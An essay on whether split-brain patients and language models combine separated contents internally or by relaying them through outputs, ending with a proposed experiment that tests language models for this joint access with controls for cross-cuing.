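1. One part of a person's brain needs some information that another part has, but no nerve pathway carries it across.
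2. The person asks for help aloud when nobody else is there.
3. The part with the information responds to the question as it would to anyone's, and the person says the answer aloud.
4. The sound returns through the ears and reaches the part that needed it.
5. The person finds the habit useful and gradually learns to do it silently.

Dennett called a link of this kind a "virtual wire". He also denied that the brain has a central place where contents must arrive to become conscious. If he was right, nobody can object that a spoken answer fails to reach such a place, because nerve signals don't reach one either.

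There is little direct evidence for this story about how the habit might have arisen. Even if it is true, it supports the distinction between access before speaking and access after. The person talks aloud because the two parts of the brain are not yet connected, and speaking gives the second part information it could not otherwise get.

The silent version is harder to classify. Someone who talks to herself without moving a muscle produces no outward behaviour, so by definition she is not cross-cuing, but she may be going through the same steps as when she spoke aloud. A split-brain patient who mouths a word is somewhere in between. If the objection to a relay is that it proceeds in steps, it applies to silent speech too, but if the objection is that the relay leaves the system, it does not, because silent speech stays inside.

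### A notebook that nobody has opened

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, went further, and their argument threatens the distinction between before and after. They proposed that if something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their case into two parts. The first concerns processes, such as arithmetic done on a calculator that someone always carries. The second concerns beliefs, and uses the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful facts in a notebook:

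1. Inga, whose memory is normal, wants to go to a museum and recalls its address. She believed that the museum was there even before she thought about it.
2. Otto looks up the same address in his notebook. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it says.
3. The notebook therefore does for Otto what memory does for Inga.
4. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was there before he looked it up.

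If this is right, Otto might have joint access to the address in his notebook and a fact in his head before he opens the notebook. A reliable relay would then give a system joint access even while the relay was not running.

However, Otto had already written the address down, and the argument gives no reason to credit him with the belief before that. In a typical joint-access test, the experimenter presents new contents on each trial, and at the start the patient has not yet drawn anything and the model has not yet written anything. Both are like Otto before he made the entry. An AI system with a file of notes from earlier sessions is more like Otto with his notebook.

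Otto also has to trust his notebook, and systems do not always treat their own outputs as reliable. When an experimenter inserts an error into the text of a model trained to reason, the model often writes "Wait" and corrects it. Such models seem to treat their text as something to check, which is sensible but makes the text less like Otto's notebook.

An internal route also takes time. In an intact brain, neither hemisphere has both halves of a scene during the brief moment before signals cross the callosum. Nobody would conclude from this delay that a healthy person lacks joint access, because the halves come together without the person having to do anything. So to decide whether a system had joint access before it produced an output, we should ask whether it could have combined the contents without first producing one. A relay through outputs that has not yet started does not meet this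 condition, however reliable it is.

### Two people with one set of notes

The philosopher Michael Lockwood replied to Hurley at her lecture. In *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, Lockwood (1994) argued that if outward signals used from birth could unify one person's consciousness, they could do the same for conjoined twins whose heads are very close together. He thought this conclusion was absurd but acknowledged that others might accept it. Downey leaves open whether twins could share a consciousness in this way, and suggests that the brain may need its parts to be close together to coordinate them.

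Twins, or any two people who pass each other notes, are good evidence against the idea that a relay creates a shared mind, but they do not show that a relay fails to produce joint access. If Ann has the 4 and writes it down for Ben, who has the 7, Ben can then use both digits, while Ann still has only the 4. The note has given Ben joint access without merging him with Ann. Likewise, if a right hemisphere draws something that the left hemisphere recognises, the left hemisphere may have joint access while the right does not. The drawing has given the left hemisphere a copy of the content without creating a larger process that includes both hemispheres.

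Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a more general objection to Clark and Chalmers in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), arguing that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Ann's pencil affects Ben's sum but does no adding. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* replies that this kind of objection misses Hurley's point, because her view rests on dynamical explanation. Such explanations treat the brain, the body and their surroundings as continually changing one another, which can make it hard to say where the thinking stops. The reply is reasonable for someone constantly adjusting her gaze to what she sees, but less so for a note that one person writes once and another reads later.

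We can decide whether Ben has joint access without settling that dispute. Even if the paper is wholly outside his mind, he has both digits once he has read it. Adams and Aizawa's objection matters for the stronger claim that he had access to both before he read it.

Lockwood also rejected Hurley's assumption that a mind is unified by the function its connections perform. He thought that if consciousness has its physical basis in the brain, the basis of its unity must be there too. This objection applies to her claim about experience but not to joint access, which is defined by what a process can do with two contents, whatever the process is made of.

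### Speed, capacity and reliability

A loop can still be too slow, too narrow or too unreliable to do what an internal connection does. Clark thinks that other parts of the mind can extend beyond the brain but consciousness does not, because he believes consciousness requires information processing with very precise timing. Pinto's team thought its patients answered too quickly for cross-cuing. Downey responds that a well-practised loop need not be slower than the callosum, but this is hard to believe when the loop runs through a muscle.

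However, a delay prevents later joint access only if the first content has faded by the time the second arrives. Someone who waits a minute for Ann's note can add the digits just as well as someone who waits a second. Speed matters more for tasks where the contents keep changing, such as catching a ball with both hands. If a process receives the left hand's position half a second late, it has joint access to the right hand's current position and the left hand's earlier one.

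In a standard transformer language model, by contrast, no route from the top layer back to the bottom one is faster than the loop through text, because a token that one pass produces is available to the very next pass. The loop's weakness is its small capacity.

Capacity also affects whether the receiver gets the same content that was sent. If Ann could only nod to tell Ben that her digit was above five, he would have joint access to his own 7 and the fact that hers was high, so he could not give the exact sum. With enough nods he could work out her digit, and then he would have joint access to both digits. A narrow channel can therefore allow joint access in principle, if there is enough time and the receiver remembers the earlier signals.

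Reliability is a matter of degree as well. If Ben misreads one note in ten, he still has joint access to the right digits the other nine times. But whether a system has joint access as a standing ability depends on how often the relay works and how easily something could interrupt it. L.B. may have had a reliable relay in one experiment and none in the next, if the second experimenter blocked the cue he was using.

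### One mind at home and two in the laboratory

Downey uses loops to revive the old idea that split-brain patients have one consciousness in everyday life and two only during experiments. Charles Marks and Michael Tye defended versions of this view because patients behave so normally outside the laboratory. In a 1971 article, Thomas Nagel had given two reasons to doubt it. First, nothing in the experiment changes the patient's brain, so nothing explains why a second mind should appear. Second, patients also act in unified ways during the experiments, often while their responses to the separated stimuli conflict.

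Downey answers the first point by arguing that the experiment does change something, because it blocks the loops that normally join the hemispheres. If those loops are part of the mind, blocking them could divide it. The same argument gives him a reply to Tim Bayne, who objected to Tye that the structure of consciousness depends on the structure of the brain, which stays the same. Downey's answer is weaker against Nagel's second point. A patient whose hemispheres disagree about a flashed word can still sit upright and follow instructions, and it is not clear which loops an experiment would have to block to explain both the disagreement and the coordinated behavior.

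Nagel thought that the ordinary idea of a single subject might break down in these patients, and *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes him as saying that it "is in difficulties". He considered the possibility that there is no right answer to how many minds a patient has. A joint-access test would still be possible, because one can test whether a process had access to both words without first counting minds.

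Bayne proposed another reading, the switch model, in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008). On this view, consciousness is never divided, because it switches between the hemispheres and only one contributes to it at a time. A drawing could then act as a reminder. The patient would be conscious of "sky" while the right hemisphere was active, and would see the drawn clouds after consciousness had switched to the left. One subject would have had both contents in turn, but would have access to them together only when the drawing brought the first one back.

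Elizabeth Schechter takes the opposite view in her book *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, arguing that a split-brain patient consists of two conscious beings that do not recognise each other's existence. In a blog post about the book, she suggests that much of the impression of unity comes from things that are not psychological, such as the patient's having one body and one face. On this view, a relay would be a message from one being to another, and the recipient would not know that someone else had sent it.

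*A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes a patient, L.B., whose right hemisphere was rating pictures by hand signals and rejected three in a row. When the experimenter asked about the last one, L.B. said, "Guess I'm antisocial". His speaking hemisphere had apparently taken the gesture for its own. A patient's sense that both contents are his is therefore weak evidence that he had access to both before the cue. Whether the patient is one subject or two, the hemisphere that had read "scraper" had to see the drawing to learn about the sky.

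### Text as a workspace

Some AI systems are built around a text store and normally bring contents together through a relay. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, stores what the model writes and feeds some of it back in later calls. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) examine language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps its observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file called the memory stream. Before the agent acts, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance, and the model receives only the highest-ranked ones.

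Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this file with the global workspace, a central store in the mind that receives information from specialised modules and sends it back to them. They argue that, if global workspace theory is correct, a system is conscious when it meets four conditions:

1. It has modules that work in parallel.
2. Their contents compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and the outcome depends on both the modules and the current state of the workspace.
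3. The workspace holds these contents, works on them and makes them more coherent.
4. It sends the results back to enough of the modules.

The Smallville agents fall short because everything goes into one file, with no clearly separate modules and no bottleneck on the way in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose an agent with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A function would periodically select 50 candidates for the workspace, including the ten most salient perceptions. Programmers could build this with existing models and no new training. They conclude that the agent would have experiences if global workspace theory is true, and they take it as uncontroversial that it would at least have access consciousness.

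In the theory, the workspace also has the function that joint-access tests examine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a suggestion by Bernard Baars, who first proposed the theory, that people need the workspace to understand a compound such as "potato soup". A word seen unconsciously can make a related word easier to recognise, but this does not seem to work for compounds. The "sky" and "scraper" example relies on similar reasoning.

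Whether the proposed agent would be cross-cuing depends on whether the system being tested is the language model or the whole agent. The sentences leave the model as text and return as text, but they stay inside the agent because the file is one of its parts. Every part of a brain also sends outputs to other parts, and nobody calls that cross-cuing. An experimenter therefore has to specify the system before calling a route a relay.

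The file does not guarantee joint access either. Suppose an agent has stored "Maria's birthday is on Tuesday" and "The bakery is closed on Tuesdays". When it plans to buy a cake, the retrieval function may select the first entry and leave out the second. The agent can access each fact, but it does not have both in that call. This resembles the access bottleneck that Bayne and Chalmers described, and making the file longer would not help. Joint access depends on whether a single call to the model receives both entries and uses them.

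Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a network of about five neurons might come close to meeting their conditions. Critics see this as a reason to doubt that the conditions are enough for consciousness. Such a small network isn't a problem for an account of joint access, since a very simple circuit can add two digits. A text store may therefore give an agent joint access without making it any more likely that the agent feels anything.

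### One pass or many

A language model has a loop even without a file, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) consider whether this loop makes up for an important difference from the brain. Loops between brain regions keep a content active in the workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction only and does nothing when it has no input to process.

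Dehaene and Naccache suggest that two features of a model may reduce this difference. Its successive layers can work through the steps of a calculation, much as the brain does over time, and while the model is writing, its outputs form a loop that connects its current internal states to earlier and later ones. They also note that all past tokens are equally and jointly available to the model's attention, whereas a person usually has to recall an old memory before combining it with a new one.

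This loop includes the cached activations as well as the words, though, so it is not simply a relay through text. Information can also be available to attention without being used, as in the small models that could not combine two facts in their prompts.

In their contribution to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long ask what would be conscious if a language model were conscious. They leave open whether each pass would be conscious separately or experience would be integrated across tokens into a single stream for each running instance of the model.

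If each pass is a separate subject, written reasoning is a series of notes between short-lived individuals. One pass outputs "Japan" and ends, and a later pass takes that word as input and outputs "Tokyo". The later pass can still have joint access to the country and the question, just as Ben can have both digits. If experience instead extends across tokens, "Japan" is more like a note that someone writes to herself.

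The second possibility does not guarantee joint access. In the experiment where Claude copied a sentence while thinking about fruit and arithmetic, the two contents mostly appeared at different positions. One stream might have included both, as a person's morning includes breakfast and a phone call, even if no pass could use them together. Conversely, a single pass could combine the two from the cached activations even if it was a separate subject that shared no experience with earlier passes.

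## A joint-report test for language models with controls for cross-cuing

The controls used on patients and models can be combined into a single test of joint access. This design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run all of it. He and Wu (2026) came closest in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, which used small networks built from separate modules that exchange messages.

In their main task, one module stored who was holding each object and another stored where each person was, so answering "Where is the football?" took both. He and Wu ran the network on one set of facts but replaced the first module's message with one it had written for a different set. In the current facts, Jeff had the football and was in the room, while Bill was in the hospital. In the other set, Bill had the football and was in the kitchen. Each way of treating the message led to a different answer:

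- "Room" if the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" if it passed on an answer that the first module had already worked out.
- "Hospital" if it took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory.

In the four main models, 97 per cent of answers were of the "hospital" kind, compared with 0.4 per cent when the message was left unchanged. Two other models differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question correctly and failed when He and Wu blocked the channel. However, one passed on a finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the contents in all 512. High accuracy and failure under blocking therefore do not show, even together, where two contents are combined. These networks have about seven million parameters and exchange vectors, so the results are only weak evidence about written reasoning, but designing a test so that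 each route gives a different answer works just as well for text.

### Two numbers and a remainder

The experimenter draws two numbers, A and B, independently and at random from 0 to 7. The model must give (A + B) mod 8, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 8. If A is 5 and B is 6, the sum is 11 and the answer is 3. The prompt keeps the numbers apart by putting each in a record about a different invented person. "Dorin's number is 5" appears near the start and "Vessa's number is 6" several pages later, with other people's numbers in between. The question comes last so that attention from its tokens can reach both records.

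For any value of B, the eight possible values of A give eight different remainders. A model with only one of the numbers is therefore right 12.5 per cent of the time, whichever answer it favours. With a plain sum, knowing that B is 7 would rule out every total below 7, so wrong answers would tend to fall near the right one and look like partial success. The model also can't produce the remainder just by writing the two numbers next to each other.

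Before the main test, the model should name each number separately and give (Dorin's number + 3) mod 8, all without written reasoning. If it cannot name a number, the main test cannot begin. The sum with 3 checks whether a single pass has enough steps to find a number and then calculate with it. Finding Vessa's number as well should not need more steps, because the model can look up both numbers at the same time.

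The arithmetic should be easy for the strongest current models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models for immediate answers to problems with five to seven nested operations. GPT-5.5 got 99.8 per cent right, but Claude Opus 4.5 got 46 per cent and Qwen3-235B got 11 per cent, so an experimenter has to measure this ability in each model.

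### How much a partial cue is worth

The limit on naming colours from yes-or-no cues applies here too. A reader that knows B and receives *k* error-free signals can sort the eight values of A into at most 2ᵏ groups. Its best possible score is therefore 2ᵏ / 8, which is 25 per cent with one signal, 50 per cent with two and 100 per cent with three.

With 100 trials, the standard error at chance is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100), or about 3.3 percentage points. A guesser gets 20 or more right about 2 per cent of the time, which is too often when there are nine conditions. A pass mark of 22 keeps the risk of any false alarm across all nine to about 5 per cent. But a reader with one signal would miss that mark about one time in five, so it would be better to run 400 trials per condition, which reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

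A reader can score 25 per cent either by receiving one reliable signal about A or by learning the whole of A on one trial in seven and guessing on the rest. The errors can separate these cases. Subtracting B from each answer, again mod 8, gives the value of A that the reader acted on. A reader with one reliable signal will confuse values only within a group, whereas one that sometimes knows A and otherwise guesses will also confuse values across groups.

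Each trial also needs new names and numbers. Van Rooyen (2026) points out in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* that a trained model has no variability of its own from trial to trial, so the variation has to come from the stimuli.

Van Rooyen also recommends running any test taken from brain research on simulated data first. His example was a test of whether responses to a faint stimulus fall into two distinct states or vary smoothly. When he applied its statistical models unchanged to data simulating a language model, they misclassified 989 of 12,000 smoothly varying datasets as having two states. A revised version made no such errors and still correctly classified 599 of 600 datasets that did have two states. For the joint-report test, the experimenter can write small programs with access to both numbers, or to B and one signal about A, and check that the scoring identifies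 each correctly.

### Conditions without a useful message

In the free condition, the model can write freely before answering, which shows whether it can do the task at all. In the matched condition, one sentence just before the question gives both numbers, and the model answers immediately. This checks whether the model can do the task when the contents start out together, like showing both words to one hemisphere.

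Telling a model to give only the answer is not enough to get an immediate answer when the numbers are apart. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had done nothing to stop models from reasoning in writing anyway. When they told 29 open models not to show any working under any circumstances, about a third of the answers to school mathematics problems were still long, so they also wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

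Forcing a bare answer instead of only asking for one made a large difference for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, even with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, written reasoning appeared to add 2.7 points when the researchers only asked for a bare answer and 16.0 points when they forced one. In the test proposed here, the answer is a single digit, so the experimenter can write "Answer:" and accept only one token. The developer's software must also report no hidden reasoning. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers, so an open model is a better choice.

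The filler condition adds a fixed count or row of dots before the answer. The experimenter should try several kinds of filler, because Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or colours reduced one Qwen model's multiplication score from about 90 per cent to almost zero. The model had stopped giving short answers, so the drop did not mean that it could no longer multiply. In another experiment, filler improved multiplication even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so a gain from filler does not always mean that the model did extra work on the problem.

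In the copying condition, the model copies an unrelated sentence and then answers. Gurnee and colleagues used such a task in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It has an advantage over filler supplied by the experimenter because the model has to use its own output for something else while it holds the numbers. Software can compare the copy with the original character by character and discard any trial where they differ, since even a missing comma could carry a signal.

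### Reasoning that the experimenter restricts, changes or reuses

Another condition allows the model to write about Vessa's number but not Dorin's, or the reverse. The model must also leave out the sum and anything else calculated from the forbidden number. A correct answer then shows that the model used the forbidden number without writing it. A similar restriction appears in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where models evaluated logical expressions without restating the input truth values. Those values still became easier to distinguish in the models' internal states at the moment of calculation.

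Models may not follow the restriction. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of the reasoning texts from several open models followed instructions about the reasoning itself, and that compliance fell on harder tasks. Those instructions covered things like language, format and length, and newer models may do better, but the experimenter has to check every text. Discarding the trials where the model broke the restriction could leave an unusually easy set, so the results should include the share discarded.

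The experimenter changes a number in the model's free reasoning and requires an immediate answer, before the model can correct the error in writing. If "Dorin's number is 5" becomes "Dorin's number is 2", an answer based on the text changes from 3 to 0. An answer of 3 means the model got the true number from a source other than the altered text.

The fresh-copy reader is a new instance of the model that receives the written reasoning and the question but never the two records. The experimenter deletes the final answer from the text and asks the reader for A, B and the remainder. Asking only for the remainder would miss cases where the text relayed just one number. For example, if the original model wrote down A and silently combined it with B, the reader would have A but could only guess the remainder. The 2ᵏ / 8 formula also gives the highest possible score for each number when the text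 contains *k* signals about it.

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) used a related method, in which one model answered from growing portions of another's reasoning. On problems from a mathematics competition, success depended largely on whether the text already contained the answer. On a broad knowledge test, it depended more on the answering model's own ability. That model could see the problem, but the reader here cannot see the numbers, so it cannot make up for a text that lacks them. *CoT-X* (2025) reports that reasoning transfers best within one family of models, so the reader should be a copy of the model under test, since a different model might fail only because it read the text differently.

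### Two instances that share only text

The last condition is built as a relay. One instance of the model sees Dorin's number and sends a message to another instance, which sees Vessa's number and answers. Dorin's number can affect the answer only through that message.

The experimenter can check the test's arithmetic by limiting the message. If the sender may write the digit, the pair should do about as well as one model in the matched condition. If the sender may choose only between "red" for 0 to 3 and "blue" for 4 to 7, the ceiling is 25 per cent. Four colours raise the ceiling to 50 per cent, and a message that is the same on every trial lowers it to 12.5 per cent. In a similar check, He and Wu tested their method on reference networks, and it identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

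The pair may fall short of these ceilings. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that language models with different views of the same maze do not reliably use messages to combine what they know. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three possible reasons: the format cannot hold the necessary information, the sender leaves it out, or the recipient does not use it properly. When the message is one digit, the experimenter can check whether the sender got it right and attribute any remaining errors to the recipient. If the pair makes many such errors, imperfect scores from a single model are not evidence against a relay.

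A pair of models linked only through their internal states would also help as a reference. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, joined two copies of a small Qwen model with a trained connection between their internal states. One copy was given the problem and the other had a calculator. The first copy solved 38 per cent of arithmetic problems alone and 96 per cent with its partner, although they exchanged no text. But the second copy wrote out the sum for the calculator, which combined the numbers, and without the calculator the pair scored 29 per cent. A pair that did the addition itself would be a better reference for an internal route.

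### What each explanation predicts

Three things could explain success in the free condition. The model may have joint access to the two numbers without writing either. It may be able to combine them only by relay. Or it may bring them together but need more steps than one pass allows to calculate the remainder. "High" in the table means close to 100 per cent.

| Condition | Joint access | Relay only | Too little serial depth |
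|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | High | High | High |
| Both numbers in one sentence, immediate answer | High | High | 12.5% |
| Numbers apart, immediate answer | High | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Numbers apart, filler text | High | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Numbers apart, copying a sentence | High | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Reasoning that may mention only B | High | High if writing one number is enough, otherwise 12.5% | 12.5% |
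| Tampered A, answers that match the false number | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | High | 12.5% |
| Fresh-copy reader of the free reasoning | Anything from 12.5% upwards | High for at least one number | High for a number or a partial result |

The table omits the text-linked pair because its route is already known. The fresh-copy reader should also read the reasoning that mentions only B. It should name A correctly 12.5 per cent of the time under every explanation, and a higher score would mean that the reasoning contained information about A.

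The matched condition distinguishes dependence on a relay from a lack of depth when the calculation alone is too long for one pass. But if finding the numbers uses up the model's layers, it may pass the matched condition and fail when the numbers are apart, just as it would if it depended on a relay. The preliminary question about Dorin's number plus 3 distinguishes these cases. A model that answers it can find a number and calculate with it in one pass, so if it fails with both numbers, the difficulty is probably in bringing them together.

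Tampering cannot show that a model lacks joint access, because a model with both numbers available internally might still trust what it has written.

### A mixed result

Real models will probably not match any column exactly. Suppose one gives these results, with 100 trials in each row:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 99 correct |
| Both numbers in one sentence, immediate answer | 96 correct |
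| Numbers apart, immediate answer | 27 correct |
| Numbers apart, filler text | 52 correct |
| Numbers apart, copying a sentence | 49 correct |
| Reasoning that may mention only B | 94 correct |
| Tampered A | 63 match the false number, 30 the true one, 7 neither |
| Reader naming A from the reasoning that mentions only B | 14 correct |

The 96 rules out trouble with the arithmetic. The 27 is too high for either a model that can only relay or one that lacks depth, since a guesser would do that well less than one time in ten thousand. If the errors are of every kind, the model was probably combining the whole of both numbers on some trials and guessing on the others. Let *f* be the share of trials on which it combined them, with the same 96 per cent accuracy as in the matched condition. Then

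0.96*f* + 0.125(1 − *f*) = 0.27

which gives an *f* of about 17 per cent. The same calculation gives 47 per cent with filler and 44 per cent with copying, a difference well within chance. Neither the filler nor the copied sentence contained the numbers, so the model can combine them without a relay on nearly half the trials if it has more room to compute.

Writing down B alone raised the score to 94. If filler of the same length does not produce this gain, the model most likely read B back and combined it with A. The reader's 14 correct answers are close to the 12.5 expected by chance, so the text did not noticeably reveal A. The tampered trials are consistent with this mixture of routes. The model used the true number on some trials despite the false one on the page, but it followed its text about twice as often.

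This model has joint access some of the time and uses a relay when it can. It scores 99 per cent in the free condition, which is close to what a model would score with either reliable joint access or none.

### What the test leaves uncontrolled

The wording or order of the permitted text could still carry a cue. A model might convey one signal by mentioning Vessa before the other people when A is low and after them when A is high. The fresh-copy reader might miss such a code if only a model that had seen the records could interpret it. Fixed sentences with a single blank for B would remove most of this freedom, but would make the condition less like ordinary reasoning.

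A model may well have memorised all 64 possible sums, but it still needs both numbers to find the right one. Memorisation becomes a problem if the model links a pair of names directly to their answer, because it can then skip the numbers. When the records are in the prompt, using new random numbers on every trial prevents this. A harder version of the test would teach the numbers through separate training documents, as Balesni and colleagues did with invented marriages and birthplaces. Changing the numbers would then require more training, and any document or practice question that included a pair of names with their answer could create the link.

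Cached activations are hardest to control. They are an internal route, so using them is not a relay, but they operate alongside the text in every condition. An experimenter with access to the model's internal states can extend He and Wu's method to the copying condition. Suppose A is 5 and B is 6 in the current run, and A is 2 and B is 4 in another. The experimenter copies the activations at the unrelated sentence from the other run into the current one:

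| Answer | What the copied activations contributed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 0 | The other run's A, which the model combined with the current B |
| 1 | The other run's B, which the model combined with the current A |
| 6 | The other run's finished answer, or both of its numbers |

Swapping single words in the J-space would not be a good substitute, because such swaps work poorly with number words. Copying activations also has limits. He and Wu replaced the internal representation of a name in a small Qwen model, which then had to look up that person's code in a table. The answer followed the new name on 71 of 128 trials, compared with 12 before. When Brauer and colleagues copied activations at filler positions between systems of equations, the answer changed 35 per cent of the time but matched the other run's answer only 6 per cent of the time. An answer of 3 would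 therefore not prove that the activations were unused.

If a model passes every condition without writing either number, and the reader finds no hint of them in its text, there is good evidence that one process had both numbers available. This would not show that the model is a single subject, because two models joined through their internal states could also pass. The controls on text would not affect the connection between them.
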